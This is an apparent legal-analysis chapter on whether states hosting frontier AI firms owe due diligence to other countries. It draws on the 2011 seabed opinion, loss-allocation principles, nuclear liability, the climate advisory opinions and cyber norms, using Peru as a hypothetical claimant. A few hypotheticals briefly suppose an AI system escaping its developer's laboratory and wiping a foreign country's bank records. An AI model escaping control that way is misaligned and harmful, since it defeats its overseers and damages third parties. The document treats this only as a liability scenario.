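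In 2008 Nauru, a tiny Pacific island country, sponsored an application by the company Nauru Ocean Resources. Nauru could not afford to mine the seabed itself, and it had assumed that it could limit its legal risk. By 2010 it was worried, and it told the Authority that a country mining its own land generally risks only what it already has, while a sponsor that had to pay for damage at sea might lose "more than it actually has".

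Nauru wanted answers to specific questions about liability, but the Authority's council asked three more abstract ones: what a sponsoring state must do, how far it is liable when its contractor breaks the rules, and what measures it must take. Eleven judges of the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a separate body within the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, answered unanimously in *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011).

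The opinion is advisory, and the United States never joined the convention it interprets. But the judges relied heavily on general international law, and French (2011), in *From the Depths*, considers the opinion relevant well beyond the seabed.

### What a sponsor must do

The convention gives sponsors a "responsibility to ensure" that their contractors follow the rules. The Chamber held that this is an obligation of conduct, so a sponsor does not break the law every time its contractor does. The formula that Ridings quoted, about best possible efforts and doing the utmost, comes from the same passage.

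The Chamber also explained why treaties use the word "ensure". It would be unreasonable to make a state liable for every violation by people under its jurisdiction, but it would also be unsatisfactory to rely only on the rule that private conduct is not attributed to the state. A claimant in an AI case needs this middle position, because the attribution rules do not cover a firm that trains a model for its own commercial reasons.

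The sponsor owes more care when the activity is more dangerous. The Chamber thought that looking for minerals was generally less risky than exploring a deposit in detail, and exploring less risky than mining it, so the standard rises at each stage. Measures that were once good enough may also become inadequate as knowledge improves. The Authority's 2000 rules on one type of deposit required contractors to use the best technology available to them, while its 2010 rules on another type required "best environmental practices". The Chamber said that the older rules should be read in light of the newer ones unless there was a specific reason not to. By the same reasoning, a host state could not keep relying on safety standards it adopted when AI models were much weaker.

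Sponsors must also carry out some duties themselves. They must help the Authority control mining, apply a precautionary approach (which the Chamber also treated as part of due diligence), and make sure that victims of pollution can claim compensation in their courts. If a contractor does not guarantee that it has the money and technical ability to obey an emergency order from the Authority, the sponsor must make sure that the contractor provides that guarantee or that the Authority gets help. The AI equivalent would be a government checking in advance whether a firm could shut down a model when ordered to.

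A sponsor that regulated its contractor properly is exempt from liability for the contractor's violations, but it can still be liable if it fails to carry out one of these direct duties.

### Why a contract is not enough

The Chamber ruled that a state cannot meet its duties through a private agreement with its contractor alone, though a small state might prefer to. The convention requires laws, regulations and administrative measures. The Chamber also gave two reasons that do not depend on the convention's text. Only the contractor could use such an agreement to hold the state to its obligations, and the agreement might be secret, so outsiders could not easily check whether the state had done its job.

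The Chamber said that, besides passing laws, a sponsor may need to take administrative measures to secure compliance, which can include active supervision. The sponsor's rules must be in force for as long as the contract runs and must cover obligations that outlast the exploration work. The sponsor must keep the rules under review and make the contractor's obligations enforceable. The Chamber suggested that national law might deal with a contractor's finances and technical capacity and set penalties, and it took note of German and Czech mining laws. But it declined to prescribe particular measures, leaving those choices to the state as long as the state acts reasonably and in good faith.

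A host state that relied on its AI firms' voluntary promises, or on safety terms in its contracts to buy their products, would fall short by this reasoning. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a seabed sponsor has to make its contractor obey detailed rules written by an international body, and no such body writes rules for AI. A host state would instead have to ensure that its firms take proper care not to cause significant harm abroad, a much vaguer duty that a government can more easily claim to have met.

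### Rules, and vigilance in enforcing them

The Chamber explained the duties of sponsoring states by drawing on paragraph 197 of the ICJ's Pulp Mills judgment. There the ICJ said that due diligence requires a state to adopt appropriate rules, to show "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", and to exercise administrative control over public and private operators, for example by monitoring what they do.

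The Institut de Droit International's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025) repeats the formula almost word for word. The Institut changed "a certain level" of vigilance to "an adequate level" and dropped the example of monitoring, but it kept the reference to private operators. More importantly, it presents the formula as part of general international law. The ICJ was interpreting a river treaty between two countries, and the Chamber was interpreting a treaty on the oceans, but a rule of general international law would bind states that have signed neither treaty.

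The formula lost legal force as it was applied more broadly. The ICJ's judgment bound Argentina and Uruguay, the Chamber's opinion bound nobody, and the Institut has no power to make law. Still, the formula is hard to dispute, since few governments would claim a right to pass laws and never enforce them. A government with no law on dangerous AI would fail the requirement to adopt rules, and one with an excellent statute but no regulatory staff able to test a model would fail the requirement to enforce them.

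After the Costa Rica road case, a government might still avoid the duty to notify by never assessing the risk. The Institut's resolution would also help with this problem. It requires a state to notify all other states if an assessment shows a risk or if the state "otherwise become[s] aware" of one, and this duty covers existing as well as planned activities. The state must carry out an assessment once there are "plausible indications" that an activity may cause harm. Brunnée, who had written about the problem in the road case, was one of the resolution's two rapporteurs.

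Peru could make only limited use of the text, which protects the environment of the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. It does not cover a pandemic or a blackout in Lima.

### No lower standard for poorer states

The Chamber held that the convention's general rules on responsibility and liability apply equally to every sponsoring state, including poor ones such as Nauru. The convention does favor developing countries in specific ways, for instance by reserving areas of the seabed for them. The Chamber feared that if the general rules were looser for poor countries, companies from rich countries would set up subsidiaries there "in the hope of being subjected to less burdensome regulations and controls". It called the states that might host them sponsors "of convenience", a name that recalls the flags of convenience under which shipowners register their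 vessels in countries with lax rules.

The Chamber allowed one exception, for the precautionary approach. States must apply it "according to their capabilities", so a rich state may have to do more than a poor one. But each state's duty depends on its own scientific knowledge and technical ability in the relevant field.

AI firms could choose host states for their weak rules in the same way. A Californian company that disliked American rules could train its models in a country with cheap electricity and no AI regulator. Under the Chamber's reasoning, that country would owe as much care as the United States. Other sources make more allowance for poor host states. Besson counts a state's capacity among the factors that set the standard, and the Institut de Droit International lists states' "differentiated capabilities and resources". The developing countries that raised Bhopal in the International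 Law Commission also had a reasonable point.

The Chamber's view is more convincing for a large training run, because a government that cannot supervise one can refuse to license the data center, just as it can refuse to sponsor a mining company. The argument is weaker if the government does not know what the company is using the data center for.

The seabed system also makes it harder for a company to escape its home government by moving. If a Californian company controlled the subsidiary in the new country, both that country and the United States would have to be sponsors. They would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could claim the whole loss from either. Customary law has no clear equivalent. The 2001 articles cover activities under a state's "jurisdiction or control", so Peru could argue that the United States still has duties over what its companies do abroad, but that claim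 would be less certain.

### The bill nobody has to pay

Under the convention, a sponsor is liable only if it failed in its own duties, damage occurred, and its failure caused the damage. The claimant must prove the causal link, because the Chamber refused to presume it. The Chamber also rejected an argument that sponsors should be strictly liable.

The contractor owes compensation for the actual damage its wrongful acts cause. If it pays in full, the sponsoring state owes nothing. If the contractor goes bankrupt, the state still owes nothing, provided it was careful or its carelessness did not contribute to the damage, and the victims bear the rest of the loss.

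Governments disagreed about whether sponsoring states should cover damage that their contractors could not pay for. The Chamber held that they need not, and that customary law could not fill the gap, because the International Law Commission's work had not made states liable for lawful acts. This could leave victims without full compensation, and the Chamber suggested that the Authority consider setting up a trust fund. The ruling was fairly reassuring for Nauru, which would not have to cover the shortfall if it passed suitable laws, supervised its company and carried out its direct duties.

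The opinion also helps Peru before any damage occurs. The Chamber said that if a sponsoring state neglects its duties but causes no damage, customary law determines the consequences of "such wrongful act". It therefore treated neglect as wrongful even without damage, 14 years before the ICJ's climate opinion, though only briefly and without addressing the rule in Article 14(3).

The gap would be much larger for AI. Suppose an AI firm has assets of $100 billion, and its next model has a one in a thousand chance of causing $5 trillion of damage abroad. The expected damage is $5 billion, so a $1 billion precaution that removed the risk would be well worth it for the world. But the firm cannot lose more than $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million. If it cared only about money, it would skip the precaution. If the disaster happened, the victims would recover 2% of their losses.

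This is why the host state's supervision matters much more than the firm's liability. A competent regulator would require the precaution. If it also followed the Chamber's suggestion and examined the firm's finances before licensing the work, it would find that no firm could pay for the worst case.

### Making the operator pay

The International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) cover the case the Chamber left open, in which the host state did everything that the duty of prevention requires and harm happened anyway. Pemmaraju traces the division of responsibility between state and operator to Julio Barboza, who proposed in 1994 that a state should be responsible for its own lack of care and the operator should be liable even when it was not at fault.

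Under Principle 4, the host state should make the operator liable without proof of fault and require it to hold insurance or other financial security. In appropriate cases, the state should require an industry-wide fund. If these measures are not enough, the state "should also ensure" that more money is available.

The Commission's reasons for dropping the need to prove fault fit AI well. It thought it unjust to make victims prove negligence in a complex technology whose workings the industry keeps secret, and it saw a stronger case for dropping the requirement when the defendant had introduced the risk unilaterally. Victims would still have to prove that the activity caused their loss, but under Principle 6 of the *Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006; unofficial copy from the Centre for International Law), foreign victims should have remedies in the host state at least as good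 as those of local victims. The farmers near the Trail smelter had no such remedy in Canada.

For the firm in the example, liability without fault changes little, because the firm would already lose everything. Insurance and a shared fund would add money, but not nearly enough. If five firms each paid $20 billion into a fund, victims would get four cents per dollar of harm instead of two. The Commission notes that insurance depends on the operator's ability to identify its risk as precisely as possible, which is very hard for a model that does not exist yet.

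The state has only a limited obligation to find the rest of the money. According to the commentary, it need not pay compensation itself or set up a government fund, and compensation can be "adequate" without being full. Like the 2001 articles, the principles cover only harm from physical consequences. The Commission also chose to make them non-binding, so they reduce the gap only if a host state decides to adopt them.

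Misuse by criminals is a further problem because the principles define the operator as whoever is in command or control of the activity at the time of the accident. If a criminal makes a virus with a downloaded model, the operator is arguably the criminal, who will not be insured. Many existing treaties also excuse an operator if someone else's deliberate wrongdoing wholly caused the damage. If the firm had released the model with weak safeguards, Peru could reply that the criminal did not wholly cause the damage. It could also cite the commentary's statement that the real principle is to put primary liability on the party with the most effective control of the risk or the ability to pay, a description that fits the developer much better than the criminal.

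### Making the state pay

The 1972 space convention leaves no such gap because it makes states absolutely liable for damage on the ground. The International Law Commission found that states accept this kind of liability "essentially" only for outer space.

If the same rule applied to AI, the host state in the example would owe $5 trillion. Its expected loss would be the full $5 billion, so it would have a strong financial reason to require the $1 billion precaution, even if it could never pay the whole bill after an accident. But the rule would also make hosting an AI firm ruinous for a small country, which is what Nauru feared about mining. Taxpayers would have to cover the damage a private company caused, unless the state could recover the money from the firm. In 1972 governments carried out almost all space launches themselves, and they would be less willing to accept such a rule for private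 companies they do not run.

### Sharing the loss in layers

Tran looks at several ways to pay for disasters that one company cannot afford, and nuclear power is the closest match. American companies were reluctant to build reactors in the 1950s because an accident could cost more than they owned. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to buy private insurance, then capped at $50 to $65 million, and backed it with a federal guarantee. In Europe, the Paris Convention on nuclear liability and its supplementary agreement provide for at least €700 million of private cover, €500 million of national money and €300 million from the member states jointly.

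Those three layers add up to €1.5 billion, well under 0.1% of the damage in the example. If an AI system caused a pandemic that killed five million people, that would be €300 per death. The layers guarantee victims some money quickly but are far too small for an AI catastrophe.

A limit on liability could leave the firm with even less financial reason to pay for the precaution. If the host state capped the firm's liability at €700 million, the expected cost of the disaster to the firm would fall from $100 million to €700,000. The Commission warned that a low limit could become "a licence to pollute". A cap makes sense only if regulators are already forcing the firm to be careful.

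Nuclear law also directs every claim to the reactor's operator. According to Tran, this includes claims over deliberate attacks and terrorism, so a similar AI rule would stop a firm from avoiding liability by blaming the criminal who misused its model. Germany and Austria objected when states drafted the Paris Convention, because the rule could make an operator owe more than it had and let other negligent parties escape liability. Tran thinks choosing whom to hold liable would be even harder for AI, where small companies build products on larger firms' models and could not cover a huge loss. That difficulty would mostly disappear if a system escaped from its developer's own laboratory.

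Tran's other main example is the scheme that compensated people injured by Covid vaccines in poorer countries. It required no proof of fault and worked even in war zones and countries with weak courts. A family in Peru would find such a scheme far easier to use than a lawsuit in California. But it needs funding, and Tran worries that public money would let AI firms keep their profits while everyone else covered their losses. He thinks public money is most justified where the government is deeply involved in the project or benefits directly from it.

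Tran also suggests that slow government action after an AI incident may do less harm than it would in a pandemic or a financial crash, which weakens the case for a public guarantee. That may be true of chatbots that give bad advice, but it is not true of an AI incident that causes a pandemic. Payments for harm on that scale would have to come from many governments, and Tran doubts that the United States and China, as rivals, would agree on how to share them.

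## The climate opinions of 2024 and 2025: one duty shared by many states

The disputes over the Trail smelter, the Albanian minefield and the road beside the San Juan each involved one state and one source of danger. At least two states host frontier AI developers, and each could argue that restraining its own firms would achieve little while the other's firms carried on. Climate change raises the same problem on a larger scale, because every country emits greenhouse gases and no country's emissions cause the damage alone. Three international courts gave advisory opinions on climate change between May 2024 and July 2025, and one of them, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), addressed this problem directly.

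### Three courts and three sources of the duty

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), whose seabed chamber gave the 2011 opinion on mining, issued the first of the climate opinions. BIICL's *A Commentary on ITLOS' Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* recounts that six small island states asked the tribunal in December 2022 what the 1982 law of the sea convention requires of its parties on climate change. The convention obliges states to take all necessary measures against marine pollution from any source. In ITLOS (2024), the judges held that greenhouse gases from human activity count as marine pollution. They read "necessary" to include measures that make prevention possible as well as indispensable ones, but they did not require states to end the pollution immediately.

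The Inter-American Court of Human Rights applies the American Convention on Human Rights. Chile and Colombia sent it questions about the climate emergency in January 2023, and it published its answer on July 3, 2025 (Inter-American Court of Human Rights, 2025). According to CEJIL's *The Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the Climate Emergency* (2025), the judges regrouped the questions into three: which rights the climate crisis affects, which procedural rights people have, and what states owe to vulnerable groups. The duty comes from each state's obligation to guarantee people's rights, so the judges did not need a rule about harm between states. They required "enhanced" due diligence, a standard that Celorio (2025) calls historic in *Advisory Opinion 32/25 on the Climate Emergency and Human Rights*. The opinion would help Peru more against its neighbors than against the United States,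 which never ratified the convention.

The ICJ's opinion followed on July 23. The UN General Assembly had asked what international law obliges states to do about greenhouse gas emissions, and what legal consequences they face if they cause significant harm. Pacific law students started the campaign for the request, and Vanuatu led it. Peru, China and the United States submitted written statements. The Court found obligations in the climate treaties, the law of the sea, human rights law and customary law. Customary law matters most for a claim over AI. Foster (2025) points out in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* that customary duties will still bind the United States after it leaves the Paris Agreement, the main climate treaty.

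Christina Voigt, who was a lawyer for the conservation body IUCN in all three proceedings, compares the opinions in *Doing the Utmost* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). ITLOS and the ICJ both called the required standard of care "stringent". All three courts treated regulating private companies as part of due diligence, since those companies carry out most of the activities in question. The Inter-American judges went into the most detail. They told states to meticulously assess any activity that could significantly harm the climate system before approving it, and to make public money for emitting activities conditional on strict compliance with national climate rules. They also wanted states to avoid technologies whose effects nobody has fully verified, which would rule out most frontier models if applied to AI.

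### Why no state can hide behind the others

The ICJ concluded that the duty of prevention covers global concerns as well as direct harm across a border. Some governments had argued that it covers only direct harm, as at Trail, and not a global process to which everyone contributes. The Court based its conclusion on its 1996 finding that states must respect the environment of areas beyond national control as well as that of other states.

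The Court then explained that the combined acts of several states and their companies can create a risk of significant harm, even if it is difficult to identify any one state's share. The duty can apply to an activity that would be insignificant in isolation, so states must assess how the activities under their control add to everyone else's.

Other governments argued that nobody could assign responsibility, because companies produce the emissions and so many countries are involved. The Court answered that the wrongful act is the state's own failure, such as not passing the laws needed to limit private companies' emissions. It added that licensing fossil fuel exploration or subsidizing fossil fuels may be part of such a failure. Peru could likewise complain that the United States had granted an AI firm permits, paid it subsidies or left it unregulated.

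Each state is responsible for its own conduct, and an injured state can bring a claim against one state without bringing claims against the others. If several states commit the same wrongful act together, the injured state can hold each of them responsible for it. Suppose the American and Chinese governments each let their firms train models without any assessment. These would be two separate wrongs, and Peru could bring a claim over either. If the two governments instead ran a joint AI project carelessly, they would have committed one wrong, and Peru could still bring a claim against either government.

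### Shares of the harm and the test for compensation

The Court thought scientists could determine each state's total contribution to global emissions, past and present. States report their emissions under the climate treaties, and researchers publish figures for individual states.

A state's share of compensation may differ from its share of emissions. Suppose a country emits 100 million tons a year but would have emitted 70 million with careful regulation. A court might base compensation on only the 30 million tons that result from the state's lack of care. The Court made no such calculation. It left the division of responsibility to individual cases and cited its 2022 judgment between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, where it had said that responsibility for parts of an injury should sometimes be divided among those who caused it.

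To get compensation, Peru would have to show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the state's breach and its own damage. This is the Court's usual test, and the Court kept it for climate change. It rejected some governments' argument that climate change is too diffuse for such a link to be proved, and it rejected other governments' request that the link be presumed.

Applying the test to climate change takes two steps. If a flood destroyed a town in Peru, a court would first ask whether the flood could be attributed to human-caused climate change, which scientists can often answer. It would then ask how much of the damage was due to the state Peru is suing, and Peru would have to prove that on the facts of its case. The Court acknowledged that the causal link is more tenuous than with local pollution, but thought the test flexible enough to apply to climate change. If the exact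 extent of the damage is uncertain, a court may in exceptional cases award a lump sum it considers fair, within the range the evidence supports.

### The factors that fix the standard

Voigt stresses that the ICJ did not treat due diligence as an obligation in its own right. If Peru accused the United States of carelessness, it would therefore have to name the duty that the United States performed carelessly, most likely the duty of prevention.

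The ICJ gave a list of the factors that decide how much care the duty demands. The applications to AI below are inferences.

- **Appropriate measures.** Besides the rules and enforcement that Pulp Mills required, measures that help people cope with climate change count, so a host state could get some credit for paying for disease surveillance abroad.
- **Science and technology.** A state must actively look for the information it needs to judge a risk, and new knowledge can raise the standard. This would remove the advantage that the Corfu Channel reasoning gives to a government that never tests anything. If a readily available technology can deal with the risk, the state must use it.
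- **International rules and standards.** These can be non-binding, and they include recommended technical practices. A widely used standard for testing models might therefore count against a government that ignored it.
- **The state's capabilities.** Richer and better-equipped states must do more.
- **Precaution.** A state that disregards plausible signs of danger is not exercising due diligence, even if the science is uncertain.
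- **Risk assessment.** A general procedure may cover many activities at once, but particularly significant projects need assessments of their own. An AI regulator could likewise use one procedure for routine models and examine the largest training runs individually.
- **Notification and consultation.** The Court repeated the rule from the river cases and thought it particularly warranted when an activity significantly affects collective efforts against the harm.

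The severity and likelihood of the harm affect all of these factors, since the Court requires more care as either increases. ITLOS had also considered urgency. The Inter-American Court added several others, including permanent monitoring, public access to information and openness about what the state is doing.

The ICJ and ITLOS both said that a court should apply the standard objectively, so a government does not decide for itself how much is enough. ITLOS accepted that each state chooses its own measures, but said that these are not "whatever measures States deem necessary". Otherwise a state could never break the rule, because it could always say that it had considered its measures sufficient.

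National climate plans illustrate the distinction. Each party to the Paris Agreement writes its own plan, and some governments argued that the contents were entirely up to them. The ICJ held that each new plan must be more demanding than the last and reflect the party's highest possible ambition, and that the plans together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. A government can still choose between, say, a carbon tax and a ban on coal, but a court can find that its plan is too weak.

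By the same reasoning, a host state could choose among licensing AI firms, inspecting them and making them liable for damage. But a court could find a voluntary code inadequate even if the state's officials sincerely believed it was enough.

### More from the richest states, something from every state

Under the climate treaties' principle of common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities, every state must act, but what each must do depends on how much it has contributed to the problem and what it can do now. The ICJ used this principle to interpret customary international law as well as the treaties.

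Governments disagreed about which states should be held to a lower standard. The Court put states on a spectrum rather than simply dividing them into developed and developing countries, and held that the standard rises as a country grows richer and more capable. Foster reports that Judge Xue disagreed because she thought the spectrum distorted the basic structure of the climate treaties.

The Court made more allowance for poverty than the Seabed Disputes Chamber had. If a state lacks the resources to obtain scientific information and act on it, its failure to prevent harm may not count as a lack of due diligence. But limited means cannot justify "undue delay or a general exemption", and even the poorest state must use the resources it has.

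The part of the principle about capabilities applies easily to AI. The United States and China both have firms and scientists able to build frontier models, so neither could plausibly claim to lack the expertise to supervise them. China could not claim a lower standard just because it calls itself a developing country. A small state that hosts a foreign company's data center might not be able to test the model, but it could read the company's risk assessment, ask another government for help or refuse the permit.

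The part about past contributions fits AI less well. Carbon dioxide emitted a century ago still warms the planet, but a training run that harmed nobody usually leaves nothing for a state to make amends for. Openly released models are an exception, since nobody can recall the copies. A state whose firms had released many dangerous models would have added to a lasting risk, rather like an early industrial emitter.

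### The General Assembly's vote and the first uses in court

On May 20, 2026, Vanuatu brought the ICJ's opinion back to the General Assembly. According to UN Transcripts' *General Assembly* (2026), an automatic transcript, about four months of negotiation had not produced a consensus. The Assembly adopted a resolution that welcomed the opinion and called on states to comply with the obligations the Court had identified. The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General for a report on how to advance compliance and put the subject on the agenda of the session that opens in 2028. Vanuatu emphasized that the resolution assigned no responsibility to any state.

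Several governments tried to change the text before the final vote. Saudi Arabia wanted the paragraph on obligations to refer only to "taking into account the views of the court as appropriate", and lost by 97 votes to 34. Kuwait's proposal to drop the future agenda item failed by 100 to 33. Algeria proposed a paragraph on finance for developing countries, which the Assembly rejected together with an amendment to the energy paragraph, by 91 to 53. The resolution then passed with probably 141 votes in favor (the number is garbled in the transcript), 8 against and 28 abstentions.

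The United States urged other countries to oppose the resolution. Its representative said that the opinion was not binding, that the climate treaties were the only source of climate obligations, and that the Court was wrong to find a duty to prevent harm to the global climate as a whole. The United States argued that such a duty would interfere with each state's right to run its own energy policy.

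The United States would probably defend its AI policy in much the same way, but not all of its arguments would carry over. It could not argue that AI treaties had replaced custom, because no AI treaty does so. It also objected to a duty covering the whole climate, not to the older rule about harm from one country to another. If a virus made in California with the help of an AI system killed people in Lima, the harm would come from an identifiable place, so the case would be closer to the Trail fumes than to global warming. Peru might therefore be able to rely on the older, narrower rule, although the United States could still argue that this rule covers only environmental harm.

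Courts began using the opinions quickly. Foster notes that the ICJ gave great weight to the ITLOS opinion when interpreting the law of the sea. In October 2025 the European Court of Human Rights drew on the new opinions in Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway, a case about oil exploration licenses. It held that a state must assess the emissions from oil production, including those from burning the oil abroad, before authorizing production. It did not find that Norway had violated the applicants' rights.

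The Norwegian case could matter for AI because it concerns what customers do with a product after it leaves the country. Before letting a company release a model, a host state might likewise have to assess what people abroad could do with it. Two ICJ judges, Bhandari and Cleveland, observed that "fossil fuels are produced in order to be burned". The host state would reply that AI models differ because no company releases them so that criminals can make viruses. That is a fair reply to the claim that misuse is certain, but risk assessments are meant to cover harms that are only possible.

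### Three host states and one catastrophe

Suppose three states host frontier AI firms, and each state's firms together have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe that kills five million people. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the three risks are independent.

The chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97.03%, so the chance of at least one is 2.97%. If one state alone removes its share of the risk, that chance falls by about a third, to 1.99%, saving an expected 49,000 lives a year. Over ten years, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 26% to 18%.

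So a host state could not excuse itself by saying that its restraint would make no difference. The ICJ did not accept that excuse even for contributions that are insignificant in isolation. The excuse would also be weaker for a host state than for most emitters, since a country that produces 1% of the world's emissions can remove only 1% of them.

The comparison with climate change works much less well after a disaster. Greenhouse gases mix in the atmosphere, so every emitter contributes to the warming that makes a flood worse, but an AI catastrophe may come from one project. If a Chinese firm's system causes deaths in Peru, American firms have contributed nothing to those deaths, even if they were just as careless and their government supervised them just as badly. Peru could seek compensation from China but might get none from the United States.

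That makes the opinions more useful to Peru before a catastrophe than after one. Before any harm occurs, all three host states owe the duty, and on the Court's 2025 view any of them can breach it. Afterward, only the state responsible for the disaster would have to pay, even if the others had also breached the duty.

Peru would be in a worse position if the system were known to have come from one of the three states but nobody could tell which. If each state had been equally careless and was equally likely to be the source, Peru could show only a one in three chance that the system came from any particular one. Because the ICJ refuses to presume causation, Peru might lose against all three, even though one of them had caused the deaths.

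Some AI disasters would have several sources. A criminal might design a virus with an American model and use a Chinese one to solve problems in the laboratory. Neither government could escape responsibility just because the other country's model had also helped, since the Court has held that concurrent causes do not by themselves excuse a state. But a court would struggle to divide the damage between them, because both models might have been essential and their contributions can't be measured the way emissions can, in tons of carbon dioxide.

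### Moving the risk abroad, and racing

The calculation also assumes that the other two states carry on as before. If one state imposes strict rules, its firms might move to a second state and raise the risk there from 1% to 2%. The chance of a catastrophe somewhere would then be 1 − (0.99 × 0.98), or 2.98%, so the strict rules would not have reduced the overall risk.

The ICJ recognized that uncoordinated efforts by individual states may not lead to a meaningful result, so it linked the duty of prevention to a duty to cooperate. States do not have to sign treaties, but they must try in good faith to reach some form of collective action. ITLOS said that taking part in global efforts does not release a state from acting on its own where appropriate. On this approach, a host state that feared losing its firms would have to both regulate them and negotiate with the countries they might move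 to. Both courts were writing about the environment, and the customary duty the ICJ described is to cooperate in protecting it.

Competition could increase the risk. If it leads each of the three states to cut safety testing, and this doubles each state's risk to 2%, the total rises from 2.97% to 5.88%. Part of each state's risk would then come from the other two states' actions.

Whether a state contributes to harm by racing is an open question. Peru could rely on the Court's statement that states must assess the cumulative effects of their activities, including activities that become significant only when they interact with other activities. If a government paid its firms to build a more capable model as fast as possible, knowing that rival governments would respond by dropping their own safety rules, an assessment that covered only the risk arising at home would leave out much of the danger.

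The host state can reasonably answer that racing, unlike the physical interaction of gases, affects other countries only through the decisions of their governments and firms. A government that drops its safety rules is responsible for doing so. Countries are also generally free to compete, and a careful state that takes the lead might make the world safer by showing that strict rules need not hold a country back.

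Racing would probably matter when a court judges how careful a government was, but rarely support a claim for compensation. A government should consider how rivals will react to its AI program, because the reaction is foreseeable and affects the risk to third countries. It is much harder to show a direct and certain link between one country's subsidies and an accident in another country's laboratory.

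Competing with a rival would also be a weak defense. A government that let its firms skip safety tests because a rival was doing the same would still be responsible for its own conduct. If it argued that stopping alone would be useless, it would have to explain what it had done to get the rival to stop too, which would be hard if it had refused even to discuss limits.

### No treaty and no agreed science

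In deciding how much care is enough, the climate courts could draw on the temperature goal governments had already agreed on and their promise to submit national plans every five years. The ICJ held that a state that complies fully and in good faith with the climate treaties, as the Court interprets them, probably also meets most of its customary duties. A state outside the treaties can satisfy custom by cooperating in an equivalent way. If it does not, it has the "full burden" of showing that its policies meet its customary duties. Foster wonders whether the Court was signaling a reversal of the usual burden of proof.

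Governments have not agreed on a limit for the worldwide risk of an AI catastrophe or on each state's share of it, so a court would have to ask what a careful government would have done. That leaves much more room for argument than a numerical limit would. If governments had agreed to keep the worldwide risk below 0.03% a year, and three host states had each promised to stay below 0.01%, a court could find that a state running a 1% risk was a hundred times over its limit. Non-binding standards could fill part of the gap, since the ICJ takes them into account, but a standard for testing models does not define how much danger is too much.

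ITLOS and the ICJ also relied on agreed science from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has published scientific assessments since 1990. ITLOS noted that most participants accepted the IPCC's authority. The ICJ normally judges care by each state's circumstances, but it thought it could set a general standard for the climate partly because the risk was "indisputably established".

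Nobody could say that about a 1% yearly chance of an AI catastrophe. The General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, and courts may one day rely on it as they rely on the IPCC, but its record is nowhere near the IPCC's. A host state would argue that without agreed findings, the "stringent" standard has no basis for AI.

Peru could answer that the ICJ also said that the care required depends on how serious the possible harm is, and that ITLOS did not require scientific certainty. Those points support a demanding standard for AI, but the ICJ's finding about the climate would not automatically apply to AI. Peru would have to prove the danger with its own experts, and the host state would call experts who disagreed.

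There is also no agreed way to measure each state's contribution to AI risk. Countries report their greenhouse gas emissions, and a ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a count of the computing power that each country's firms use for training. But one training run can be far more dangerous than another of the same size, depending on what the models learn and how well the firms guard them, so a court could not tell from such a count how much of the risk each state had created.

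## Cyber operations: whether the duty reaches beyond the environment

Almost all the detailed law on cross-border harm comes from disputes about pollution, and international courts have confined their climate rulings to environmental harm. Suppose an AI system escapes from a Californian laboratory and wipes the records of Peru's banks. The environment is unharmed, so Peru has a claim only if the United States' duty to take care covers other kinds of harm.

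Governments have argued for more than a decade, in their talks on hacking, about whether the duty reaches beyond the environment. In hacking, as with AI, private actors often cause the damage, the harm crosses the border as data, and the victims may lose money or services rather than their health. Governments' positions on hacking are therefore the best evidence of what they would accept for AI.

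### Voluntary wording at the United Nations

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used" for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. The wording closely follows the Corfu Channel judgment, but uses "should" where the judgment refers to an obligation. The experts also labeled it a voluntary, non-binding norm. The General Assembly adopted their report by consensus, as Coco and de Souza Dias note, so even governments that consider the duty binding accepted a text that does not call it binding.

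A later group of experts from 25 states explained the norm in 2021. According to UNIDIR's summary, a state counts as knowing of an attack if it is aware of it or has been notified in good faith. It should then take appropriate, reasonably available and feasible steps to detect, investigate and stop the attack. The experts did not ask states to monitor all computer activity in their territory.

For AI, the norm's main weakness is that it applies only once someone is carrying out a wrongful act, whereas the 2001 articles on hazardous activities require precautions beforehand. Training a model is not a wrongful act, so a government could comply with the norm without ever reviewing a company's plans to train a dangerous one. It would have to respond only when it knew that the model, or a criminal using it, was attacking another country's computers.

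A working group open to all UN members ended five years of talks in July 2025. Digital Watch, which reports on internet policy, said the European Union, Switzerland, Canada and others complained that a late draft did not adequately reflect the discussions of due diligence. The chair, Singapore's ambassador, urged governments not to reopen what he called a "finely balanced package". According to Digital Watch, several delegations supported the final report while regretting parts of it, and the Arab Group was concerned that the negotiators had removed the sections on international law. The talks then moved to a permanent body. In June 2026 UNIDIR still listed the legal status of due diligence in cyberspace as an open question, along with how much harm triggers the duty and what a state has to know.

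*Due diligence*, a page in an online guide from NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia (CCDCOE), lists Canada among the states that treat due diligence as a voluntary norm. Canada's complaint therefore does not mean that it accepts a binding duty.

### Which governments call it law

Many governments have published views on how international law applies to hacking. The table below combines the lists in Coco and de Souza Dias with those in *A general obligation of due diligence in international law?* (2024), a post on the *European Journal of International Law*'s blog, EJIL: Talk!, that argues against a general duty.

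| Position on a binding duty to act against harmful cyber operations | States |
|---|---|
| Support it in some form | Austria, Chile, Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Denmark, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Guatemala, Guyana, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Peru, Romania, South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland, and the African Union for its 55 members |
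| Doubt or deny that it exists | Argentina, Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, the United States |
| Use voluntary wording, or say that states would first have to develop such a rule | Australia, Canada, China, Poland, Singapore |

Peru is among the supporters, which would help it in a claim because it would have backed the duty before the damage occurred. But the two main host states for frontier AI, the United States and China, have not accepted the rule. The United States listed "cybersecurity due diligence" as an emerging norm in 2011, but in 2021 it said it had not identified the state practice and acceptance as law that would support a general obligation. China's 2021 statement uses the language of a voluntary norm, which stops short of rejecting the rule.

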